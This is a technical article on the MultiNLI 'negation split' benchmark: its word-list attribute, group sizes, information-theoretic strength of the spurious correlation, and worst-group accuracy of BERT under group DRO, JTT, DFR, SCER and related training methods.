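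The oldest definition of negation is also the widest. Williams and colleagues identified negation with parser tags and found it in 31% of the development pairs, just under half of which were contradictions. Because this is a share of pairs, it may include some in which only the premise contains negation.

This pattern is expected, because a parser or a long word list finds negation in all sorts of sentences, including true ones, while the four-word rule starts from words that Gururangan and colleagues singled out because they are associated with contradiction. The strength of the correlation in the negation split therefore depends partly on the choice of words, and a researcher could weaken or strengthen it by editing the list.

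### What "negation words" means in later papers

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the split to test a method that trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. They take the attribute from Sagawa and colleagues and describe it as "the presence of negation words in the second sentence", but don't list the words there. Chen and colleagues, who refine the method, also write of negation words. A reader of either paper would naturally assume that "He did not leave" has the attribute, but it does only in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

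Sagawa and colleagues used the term "negation" loosely from the start. They name the two values of the attribute "negation" and "no negation", and their introduction gives contradictions "with no negation words" as an example of a group on which a model that relies on the correlation would do badly. Under their rule, that group includes contradictions whose only negation word is *not*. Good accuracy on the "no negation" groups therefore doesn't show that a model does well on sentences without negation.

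A word search supplied all the marks on MultiNLI, although the phrase also suggests that somebody judged each sentence. Anyone can replace the word list and regroup the corpus with almost no effort. Liu and colleagues motivate their method by the expense of human judgments. In a dataset of online comments, for example, someone has to record every demographic group that a comment mentions.

Scores under the two lists are not comparable, although both are reported as worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. With ordinary ERM training, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with early stopping, and 72.0% in Chen and colleagues'. The longer list is only one possible reason for the difference, because Chen and colleagues also trained on nearly twice as many pairs and made two passes through the data instead of three.

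## The six groups and how much the attribute predicts

Each of the six groups combines one label with one value of the negation attribute. Sagawa and colleagues needed enough labelled test pairs from every group to score a model on each, but the official version of the corpus didn't have them.

### Why the data had to be reshuffled

The official test set's labels are hidden, so researchers can score a model on it only through online leaderboards, which don't report accuracy by group. The development set is too small to measure accuracy reliably on the rare groups. Entailments with a negation word make up about 0.7% of the corpus, so the development set's 20,000 pairs would contain only about 150 of them.

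Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development sets, removed the pairs without a gold label, and randomly split the rest into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of the pool as 412,349 pairs. That is 353 fewer than the two official sets contain, which fits the 1.8% of development pairs on which the annotators reached no majority. The new split has 206,175 training pairs, 82,462 validation pairs and 123,712 test pairs. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the same figure for the test set.

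At the same proportions, the new test set should contain about 900 entailments with a negation word instead of 150. The gain in precision is easy to estimate. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ test pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets two-thirds of the group right, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.8 percentage points with 150 pairs and 1.6 points with 900. A five-point difference between two training methods could easily be noise with 150 pairs but would probably be real with 900.

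With this split, a model trains on only about half as many pairs as the official split allows. The test set also has the same skewed proportions as the training set, because Sagawa and colleagues had no way to produce more entailments with negation words. For Waterbirds, they built the images themselves, so they could place equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water in the validation and test sets.

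The reshuffle probably also put many of the same premises in both the training and test sets. Each premise appears with three hypotheses, so if Sagawa and colleagues shuffled single pairs, as their description suggests, about three-quarters of the test pairs share their premise, but not their hypothesis, with at least one training pair ($1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$). The pool also includes the development pairs from the five genres that the official training set leaves out, so the negation split probably does not test performance on unfamiliar genres, unlike the official mismatched set.

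### The counts

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the size of every group. It numbers the labels without naming them, but the names are clear because Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 1,521 as entailment with a negation word, and the label with by far the most negation words must be contradiction.

| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word | Total | Share with a negation word |
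|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 68,656 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 68,897 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 68,622 | 2.9% |
| All training pairs | 191,504 | 14,671 | 206,175 | 7.1% |

The bottom row shows how rare the attribute is: 14,671 of 206,175 hypotheses, or 7.1%, contain one of the four words.

Of the 14,671 pairs with a negation word, 11,158 (76.1%) are contradictions, 13.6% are neutral and 10.4% are entailments. Of the 191,504 pairs without one, 57,498 (30.0%) are contradictions, so contradiction is about two and a half times as likely when a negation word appears. By the measure used in the earlier word counts, the attribute's PMI with contradiction is log₂(0.761 / 0.333) ≈ 1.19, about the same as that of the Indonesian *tidak*.

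Only 11,158 of the 68,656 contradictions, or 16.3%, contain a negation word, so a model has to recognize the other five-sixths some other way. The 16.3% is slightly above the 14.0% maximum implied by the word shares of Gururangan and colleagues, possibly because they counted "No" at the start of a sentence separately from "no".

The 57,498 contradictions without a negation word also run against the correlation, but they make up 28% of the training data. A model that took the absence of the four words as strong evidence against contradiction would get a large part of its training set wrong, and ordinary training would correct it. The two minority groups, entailments and neutral pairs with a negation word, need closer attention because they together make up only 1.7% of the data, so a model can get them wrong with little effect on its average loss.

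The proportions are nearly the same in the validation set, where 7.3% of the hypotheses have a negation word and 76.7% of those pairs are contradictions.

### Guessing from the attribute alone

Suppose a classifier sees neither sentence and knows only whether the hypothesis contains one of the four words. Its best strategy is to pick the most common label in each column of the table: contradiction if there is a negation word, entailment if there is not. On the training pairs this is right

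$$\frac{11{,}158 + 67{,}376}{206{,}175} = 38.1\%$$

of the time. Always answering entailment, the most common label overall, is right 68,897 / 206,175 = 33.4% of the time. The attribute therefore adds 4.7 points, and no other rule that uses only the attribute can do better on these pairs. The whole improvement comes from the column with negation words, where the classifier switches its answer from entailment to contradiction, gaining 11,158 correct answers and losing 1,521.

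The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues gained about 18.5 points over its baseline on MultiNLI (53.9% against 35.4%), roughly four times the 4.7 points the rule gains on the reshuffled training pairs. The ratio is only approximate because they scored their fastText classifier on the official matched set, where the most common label is a little more common. The rule gains 4.9 points on the reshuffled validation pairs, so its result at least doesn't depend much on which part of the split is used.

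The four negation words can explain only a small part of the hypothesis-only result. Contradictions with a negation word make up 5.4% of the training pairs. If the matched set has a similar mix, these pairs would account for only about a tenth of the fastText model's correct answers, even if it labelled all of them correctly. Most of the rest must come from other cues or from guessing.

The 17-word list of Chen and colleagues would capture more of the artifact. If it flags nearly 18% of the training pairs and about 65% of those are contradictions, guessing from it alone would gain about 8 points. Its words are less strongly correlated with contradiction than those in the four-word rule, but the list applies to so many more pairs that it predicts the label better overall.

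### The same comparison in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when a cue changes the best guess. Mutual information also reflects cases where a cue makes a label more or less likely without changing the guess. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) describes mutual information as a common way to measure how strong a spurious correlation is.

The calculation starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is:

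$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

With three equally likely labels, the entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and the training labels are so evenly balanced that their entropy is the same to three decimal places. Mutual information is the average amount by which this uncertainty falls once the attribute $A$ is known:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

For hypotheses with a negation word, the label probabilities are 0.761, 0.104 and 0.136, and the entropy is

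$$-0.761\log_2 0.761 - 0.104\log_2 0.104 - 0.136\log_2 0.136 \approx 1.030 \text{ bits.}$$

For hypotheses without one, the probabilities are 0.300, 0.352 and 0.348, and the entropy is about 1.581 bits. Weighting the two entropies by how often each case occurs gives

$$I(Y;A) \approx 1.585 - (0.071 \times 1.030 + 0.929 \times 1.581) \approx 0.043 \text{ bits.}$$

On average, the attribute removes 2.7% of the uncertainty about the label. Finding a negation word removes about 0.55 bits, more than a third of the uncertainty, but only one pair in fourteen contains one. In the other pairs, its absence removes less than 0.004 bits, because their labels are almost as evenly balanced as those in the whole corpus.

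Holstege and colleagues also list the group sizes for Waterbirds and CelebA. The same formula gives very different results for them.

| Training set | Attribute | Entropy of the label, in bits | Mutual information, in bits | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water background | 0.786 | 0.542 | 69% |
| CelebA | gender | 0.608 | 0.084 | 14% |
| MultiNLI | negation word in the hypothesis | 1.585 | 0.043 | 2.7% |

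Researchers often report worst-group accuracy on these three datasets side by side, but the attribute can help a model much less on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* similarly finds, from the group sizes, a dominant spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA but not in MultiNLI, where a model has to use other features to do well. By mutual information, though, CelebA is closer to MultiNLI than to Waterbirds. On CelebA, predicting from gender alone is no better than always guessing the most common label, since most of the women in the training photographs have dark hair too.

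None of this shows that a trained model will ignore the four words. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* objects that mutual information leaves out how hard the task is to learn compared with the cue. Noticing the word *never* is probably much easier than working out whether one sentence contradicts another, so a model may pick up the cue early in training and keep using it even though it helps with few pairs. Experiments on BERT are needed to show whether it does this.

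The small size of the two minority groups limits what they can show about artifacts in general. They contain 1.7% of the training pairs, while Gururangan and colleagues' Hard set contained 46% of the matched pairs. A model could label every pair in the minority groups correctly and still rely on hypothesis-only cues for the 93% of pairs that contain none of the four words.

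## Worst-group accuracy and the training methods tested on it

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever of the six groups it handles worst. For a model $f_\theta$ and a test set with $n_g$ pairs in group $g$, the formula is

$$\min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

The term in the sum is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so each group's sum divided by $n_g$ is the share of its pairs that the model labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the six shares.

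Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the negation split with ordinary training (ERM) and reported its test accuracy on every group:

| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 77.0% | 94.5% |
| Entailment | 86.1% | 80.4% |
| Neutral | 81.8% | 67.9% |

The average of these figures, weighted by group size, is 82.4%, while the worst-group accuracy is 67.9%. Only about 1% of the pairs are neutral with a negation word, so if the model had labelled all of them wrongly, its average accuracy would have fallen by 0.7 points, but its worst-group accuracy would have been zero.

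### Which group is worst

In Liu and colleagues' results, neutral pairs with a negation word are the worst group by nine points. Contradictions without negation words and entailments with a negation word have the second-lowest and third-lowest accuracy. A reader of the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues might have expected one of these two to be the worst, because the paper's introduction uses the first as its example and the second is the smallest group.

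Sagawa and colleagues don't say which group was worst in their own MultiNLI runs, but their error margins contain a hint. For one ERM model they report a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with a binomial standard deviation of 1.6 points. Working backwards from the standard-error formula, that implies

$$n \approx \frac{0.664 \times 0.336}{0.016^2} \approx 870$$

test pairs, or between about 820 and 930 once rounding is allowed for. The test set should hold about 900 entailments with a negation word and 1,200 neutral pairs with one, so the figure fits the entailments. Either that group really was the worst, or Sagawa and colleagues used the size of the smallest group to calculate the margin. The second explanation seems likelier, since Liu and colleagues' model did more than 12 points better on these entailments than on the neutral pairs.

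*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, also reports that neutral pairs with a negation word are the hardest group on the official development set.

ERM classifies 77.0% of the contradictions without a negation word correctly, so a method that improved only the two minority groups could raise worst-group accuracy to at most 77.0%. To go higher, it would also have to improve accuracy on these contradictions, which make up 28% of the data.

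### How group DRO works

Sagawa and colleagues wanted to train directly for the worst group. ERM minimizes the average loss over all training pairs, whereas group DRO takes the average loss of each group separately and minimizes the largest of them:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Group size does not affect this objective. When the 1,521 entailments with a negation word have the highest average loss of any group, they determine its value, and the 67,376 entailments without one have no influence. The method requires a group label for every training pair.

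Recomputing six group averages over the whole training set before each update would be far too slow, so Sagawa and colleagues use an online algorithm, which updates the model after seeing a few examples. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the six weights always add up to one. The largest of six losses is also the largest weighted average that anyone can make of them, since the best choice is to put all the weight on the largest. The algorithm therefore raises the weights of groups with high losses while it trains the model to lower the weighted loss. It repeats these steps:

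1. Choose one of the six groups at random, each with the same chance.
2. Draw a training pair from that group and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
4. Divide all six weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that pair, with the size of the adjustment multiplied by the group's new weight.

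Suppose all six weights start at 1/6 and the first step picks neutral pairs with a negation word. The model gives the correct label a probability of 13.5%, so the loss is 2.0. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the group's weight becomes $0.1667 \times e^{0.02} = 0.1700$. The six weights add up to 1.0034, and dividing by that sum gives 0.1695 for this group and 0.1661 for each of the others. The algorithm then multiplies the parameter update by 0.1695.

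One step barely changes the weights, but the changes accumulate. If the loss stayed at 2.0 on this group and 0.5 on each of the others, then after 100 draws from every group, this group's weight would be 47% and each of the others would have about 10.5%. The weights barely change once the model fits every training pair almost perfectly, because the losses are close to zero and step 3 multiplies each weight by roughly one.

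In practice, Sagawa and colleagues process small batches of pairs instead of single pairs. An earlier algorithm for group DRO trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, which they found unstable in some settings. Changing the group weights gradually fixed this and let them prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. BERT's loss isn't convex, so the evidence for using the algorithm there is experimental. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

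### The 2019 results with BERT

Sagawa and colleagues first trained BERT for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then repeated the experiment with early stopping after three epochs, the number BERT's developers had suggested.

| Training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, training pairs | Worst-group accuracy, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 20 epochs | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
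| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| ERM, 3 epochs | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, the two methods give nearly the same result. BERT has enough parameters to fit almost every training pair, including the rare ones, and a model with almost no loss on any pair is close to optimal under both objectives, so group DRO has little left to correct. The model still does poorly on the worst group at test time because it fails to generalize from that group's few training pairs.

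BERT cannot fit every training pair in three epochs, so the choice of objective affects which pairs it gets right. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 11.7 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Early stopping alone barely improved ERM's worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried stronger L2 penalties, which add the squared size of the parameters to the loss and make it harder to fit every example. They tested seven strengths from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to the default model's or worse. But strong penalties worked well with group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 6.7% to 86.0% on Waterbirds and from 25.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

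One alternative to group DRO is to give the rare groups a larger fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by drawing from every group with equal probability, a method they call upweighting. It scored 64.8% on the worst group in MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ERM in the same experiments and 77.7% for group DRO. The difference between upweighting and ERM is no larger than the standard deviation of either score, so it is safer to conclude that upweighting did no better than ERM than that it did worse. On the other two datasets, upweighting came within six points of group DRO.

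If an epoch still has 206,175 draws, upweighting takes about 34,400 from each group. Each entailment with a negation word then appears about 23 times per epoch, while only about half of the entailments without one appear. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Their group DRO algorithm also draws the groups equally often, but it changes the weights as the losses change, so a group that the model already fits well gradually loses weight to the others.

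They also show that even carefully chosen fixed weights can fail. A simplified version of their counterexample has two training examples and three possible models. The first model has a loss of 0 on one example and 1 on the other, the second has the reverse, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the third because its worst loss is lowest. Minimizing a weighted average never does, because for any weights that add up to one, either the first or the second model averages 0.5 or less. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem.

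The theory doesn't show that this is what went wrong on MultiNLI. A resampling method that uses group labels later scored 72.3%, which suggests that something else also went wrong.

### Methods that use fewer group labels

Group labels are expensive to collect for many datasets, so several later methods try to train without them. MultiNLI is one of the standard datasets for testing these methods.

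Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, trains a first model, uses its errors to guess which examples are rare, and repeats those examples several times in the training data for a second model. The first model's training has to stop early because a model that had fitted every training example, as in the 20-epoch runs, would make no errors on them.

JTT's guess works much less well on MultiNLI than on the image datasets. In Waterbirds, the worst group was about 16 times as common among the first model's errors as in the training data, and in CelebA about ten times. In MultiNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word were only 2.2 times as common. The first model misclassified 67.1% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of its errors. These figures imply that it got about 60,000 pairs wrong, or about 30% of the training set, so nearly all the pairs that JTT repeats come from other groups.

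JTT nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.9% to 72.6%, which is about half of the distance to group DRO's 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Liu and colleagues compared it with two other methods that don't use group labels in training:

- CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest losses, which it selects again as training proceeds. On MultiNLI, the best fraction was one half. It scored 68.0%.
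- Learning from Failure trains two models side by side. It steers the first towards easy examples and gives the second extra weight on the examples that the first finds hard. It scored 70.2%.

All of these methods still need group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the number of epochs by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a group label for every validation pair. When they tuned JTT for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

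Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) replaces only the last layer of a trained network, the layer that turns the network's internal representation of a pair into a label. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, use it to study where the gains of group DRO and similar methods come from. A researcher trains the whole model with ERM, then replaces its last layer with a logistic regression fitted on held-out pairs with equal numbers from each group. In this balanced data, a negation word no longer makes contradiction more likely. To reduce noise, the procedure averages the layers fitted on ten balanced samples.

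On MultiNLI, the held-out data comes from the validation set, whose smallest group has 613 pairs. A balanced sample can therefore have at most 3,678 pairs, less than 2% of the size of the training set. Retraining on a sample this small raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 72.6%.

Izmailov and colleagues found that after they retrained the last layer, no specialized training method beat ERM by more than one or two points across their six datasets. They concluded that group DRO mostly learns a better last layer and that ERM learns almost equally good representations. On MultiNLI, though, ERM with a retrained last layer falls about five points short of the 77.7% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO.

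Recent methods mostly go back to using group labels throughout. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, propose SCER, which adds a term to a loss on the worst group. It computes the average representation of each group. The difference between pairs with the same label, with and without a negation word, gives a "spurious" direction, and the difference between labels with the same attribute gives a "core" direction. The added term pushes the last layer away from the first direction and towards the second. Park and colleagues compare it with, among others:

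- ReSample, which draws rare kinds of example more often. They list it among the methods that use group labels in training, so it presumably balances the six groups.
- LISA, which blends training examples from different groups.
- PDE, which starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.
- ElRep, which penalizes large values in the network's final representation.

### Scores on the split

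The table gives results for BERT on the negation split. "Tuning" means the researchers used group labels on the validation set to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

| Method | Reported by | Where group labels enter | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | tuning | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting | Sagawa and colleagues | training and tuning | 81.2% | 64.8% |
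| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | training and tuning | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| ERM | Liu and colleagues | tuning | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CVaR DRO | Liu and colleagues | tuning | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | tuning | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | tuning | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| ERM | Izmailov and colleagues | nowhere | – | 67.5% |
| ERM, then DFR | Izmailov and colleagues | last layer | – | 72.6% |
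| ERM | Park and colleagues | tuning | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| ReSample | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| LISA | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| PDE | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| ElRep | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 69.0% | 66.8% |
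| SCER | Park and colleagues | training and tuning | 80.4% | 76.8% |

The methods with the highest scores all use group labels in training. Without them, the best result is 72.6%, which JTT and DFR both reach using very different methods. PDE and ElRep use the labels, but their worst-group accuracy is no better than ERM's and their average accuracy is about 12 points lower. Park and colleagues list high scores for both on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, but scores below ERM's on MetaShift, another image dataset, so their performance seems to depend on the dataset.

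No score in the table is higher than the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019. SCER beats group DRO by 0.8 points in Park and colleagues' comparison, but their score for group DRO is 1.7 points below the original. Evidently, two teams' results for the same method can differ by more than the gap between two methods.

BERT also has little room left to improve in worst-group accuracy. The lowest of the six group accuracies can't exceed their weighted average, which is at most about 83% in these experiments. Worst-group accuracy is only 3.7 points below average accuracy for Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model, compared with 16.4 points for their ERM model. Further progress would have to come mainly from a model that is better at the whole task.

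In the *UNMASK* experiments, switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised worst-group accuracy under ERM from 62.1% to 71.3% without using group labels. This fits what Izmailov and colleagues found on image datasets, where models with higher average accuracy generally also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. They report similar observations for MultiNLI.

The scores here all come from BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). They are weak evidence about present-day large language models, which can judge a pair from a written instruction without fine-tuning on the split. Group DRO, JTT and the other methods change how a model learns from the split's training pairs, so they do not apply to a model that was never trained on those pairs. A gap between such a model's six group accuracies would need a different explanation from the one Sagawa and colleagues gave for BERT.

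### Sampling error

Worst-group accuracy usually depends on one of the smallest groups, so chance affects it much more than it affects average accuracy. The negation split's test set should have about 1,200 neutral pairs with a negation word. For a model that labels 70% of such pairs correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1200}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The same model's average accuracy over all 123,712 test pairs would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. In worst-group accuracy, group DRO's lead of more than 11 points over ERM is far too large to be due to chance, but SCER's lead of 0.8 points over group DRO is well within the margin of error.

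Park and colleagues report a spread of about half a point for both methods across three training runs with different random seeds, all scored on the same test pairs. This spread shows how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it would vary with a different sample of pairs. Comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise than the standard errors suggest, because models tend to get the same pairs wrong. Few papers report how many pairs two models disagree on, though, so readers usually can't work out the exact margin of error.

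Tuning for worst-group accuracy is also noisy. The validation set has 797 neutral pairs with a negation word, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points at 70% accuracy. A researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy will be choosing partly by luck. Sagawa and colleagues expected this tuning to be noisier when the validation set is skewed, as MultiNLI's is.

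Some researchers test on the official matched development set instead, which has only 87 neutral pairs with a negation word. The standard error at 70% accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{87}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points,}$$

and a single pair is worth more than a point. *UNMASK* reports its scores on this set, as averages of three training runs with the standard deviation between runs:

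| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1% ± 4.1 | 71.3% ± 5.0 |
| JTT | 62.5% ± 3.7 | 70.1% ± 5.0 |
| DFR | 37.9% ± 8.1 | 70.9% ± 3.5 |
| DFR with fine-tuning | 68.6% ± 2.9 | 74.0% ± 3.3 |
| SCER | 73.9% ± 1.7 | 77.0% ± 2.0 |

With RoBERTa, SCER labelled 67 of the 87 pairs correctly on average, five more than ERM. Two other methods had the same average as SCER. JTT was indistinguishable from ERM with either model, although it gained almost five points in Liu and colleagues' larger test.

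DFR with BERT scored 24 points below ERM, a gap that chance can't explain. Izmailov and colleagues found a gain of five points with the same model. The two teams probably retrained the last layer on different data or in different ways, which suggests that DFR can be sensitive to such choices.

Small groups also lower measured worst-group accuracy on average, because the minimum tends to come from a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 77% on both minority groups. The development set has 87 neutral pairs with a negation word and, at the corpus's usual proportions, about 70 entailments with one. The lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 74%, nearly three points too low. On the negation split's larger test set, the bias is less than one point. Equally good models will therefore tend to score lower on the development set than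 on the negation split, and the bias is largest for methods that make the groups equally accurate.

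## Whether low scores on the rare groups show reliance on negation words

Papers that report worst-group accuracy on the negation split usually take a low score as a sign that the model uses negation words as a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". The reasoning has three steps:

1. In the training set, 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions.
2. A model trained with ERM gets more entailment and neutral pairs wrong when the hypothesis has a negation word than when it has none.
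3. The model has therefore learned to answer "contradiction" when it meets such a word, and this habit causes the extra errors.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, while step 3 is a claim about how the model reaches its answers. The score can't establish that claim because accuracy doesn't show which wrong label the model chose. Labeling a neutral pair as entailment lowers the score exactly as much as labeling it as contradiction.

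### Other reasons for a low score

The model may score low on the rare groups simply because it saw too few examples of them in training. Holstege and colleagues count fewer than 2,000 training pairs in each.

The pairs in the rare groups may also be inherently harder to classify. In an invented example, the premise is "He bought a winter coat in March" and the hypothesis is "He had never owned a winter coat before". Most readers would call this pair neutral, but some will feel that the premise suggests the hypothesis is true, or that it is false.

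Wrong labels can lower measured accuracy, especially in small groups. Suppose 2% of all real contradictions were labeled neutral. That would affect about 230 pairs with a negation word, or 11% of the neutral group with negation, and about 1,170 pairs without one, or less than 2% of the neutral group without negation. A model that correctly called these pairs contradictions would lose far more accuracy in the smaller group, and the predictions counted as errors there would lean toward contradiction even if the model did not rely on negation words.

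Another possibility is that the model understands negation badly. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, built inference pairs around negation that covers only part of a clause, as in "The man with no hat left". Pretrained models found these pairs harder than earlier negation tests. In the experiments of *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), larger, open-weight language models also often completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation weakened their preference for "bird", but some of their attention modules (parts that pass information between words) pushed them toward it. Switching off some of those modules largely corrected the preference.

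A model that ignores a negation makes different errors from one that takes it as a sign of contradiction. Suppose a model reads "He never left" as "He left". If the premise is that he left at noon, the correct label is contradiction, but the model will predict entailment. If the premise is that he stayed all night, the correct label is entailment, but the model will predict contradiction. If the premise is about something else, both readings are neutral and the model does no worse than usual.

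| Explanation | Accuracy on contradictions with a negation word | Errors on the two minority groups | Effect of rewording a contradiction without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word works as a shortcut to contradiction | high | mostly toward contradiction | probability of contradiction falls |
| Too few training pairs | lower than without the word, since these pairs are rarer | no particular direction | no particular direction |
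| Harder or ambiguous pairs | no clear prediction | toward whichever label is the close alternative | little change |
| The model ignores negation | low, with errors toward entailment | toward contradiction on entailment pairs, few extra errors on neutral pairs | probability of contradiction rises |

### What the group scores can rule out

The group accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported for BERT count against two of the rival explanations. Contradictions with a negation word are a fifth as common in training as contradictions without one, yet BERT was far more accurate on them (94.5% against 77.0%). That is hard to explain by rarity, and a model that ignored negation would do the opposite. Such a model should also have no special trouble with neutral pairs that contain a negation word, but BERT's accuracy was 14 points lower on those than on neutral pairs without one. For entailment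 pairs the drop was 6 points, although entailment pairs with a negation word are rarer than neutral pairs with one.

Rarity still matters, since Sagawa and colleagues' 20-epoch model memorised the rare pairs without learning to generalise from them. But group DRO with early stopping did much better with the same pairs, so their number alone doesn't explain the low score. The gain that Izmailov and colleagues got by retraining only the last layer also suggests that the network had learned more about these pairs than its predictions reflected. Rarity and the shortcut are compatible explanations. If the training set had 30,000 neutral pairs with a negation word, predicting contradiction for them would raise the average loss, and ERM would correct the model.

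Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the low scores. The easy contradictions could be easy because workers negated the premise piece by piece, and the neutral pairs could be hard for the reasons above. In a relevant test, Jones and colleagues let BERT abstain on the half of the MultiNLI test pairs on which it was least confident. On the pairs it answered, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst group. Abstaining thus removed nearly four-fifths of the error rate in the second-worst group and less than a third in the worst.

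A quarter of BERT's most confident answers on the worst group were wrong. If the group's pairs were merely ambiguous, the model would probably be unsure about them, and dropping its unsure answers should remove most of the errors. Reliance on a shortcut could explain the confident errors, but so could wrong labels. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with group DRO models, abstaining improved accuracy in every group and left much smaller differences between groups. The pairs and their labels had not changed, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause. However, a model's confidence is only a rough guide to how ambiguous people would find a pair. The effect was also milder on MultiNLI than on CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more often.

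### Adding an irrelevant negation

A more direct approach is to change the sentences. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues did this in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), before the negation split existed. They first read 100 errors that the best sentence-encoding model of the time had made on the matched development set, and attributed 13 to negation words that led the model to answer contradiction. In one, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The model answered contradiction instead of entailment. Reading errors can suggest a cause but not confirm it, and Naik and colleagues found no obvious cause for 26 of the 100.

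Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. Because the added clause is always true, the correct labels stay the same. They also ran a version with "and true is true", which contains no negation. They designed this second version to measure the effect of reduced word overlap, but it also works as a control. People who labelled pairs of this kind agreed with the original labels 91% of the time, so the odd ending doesn't confuse human readers much.

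| Model | Original pairs | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM (Nie and Bansal) | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| BiLSTM with attention within the sentence | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% |
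| Average | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% |

(A BiLSTM is a type of network, common before BERT, that reads a sentence in both directions.)

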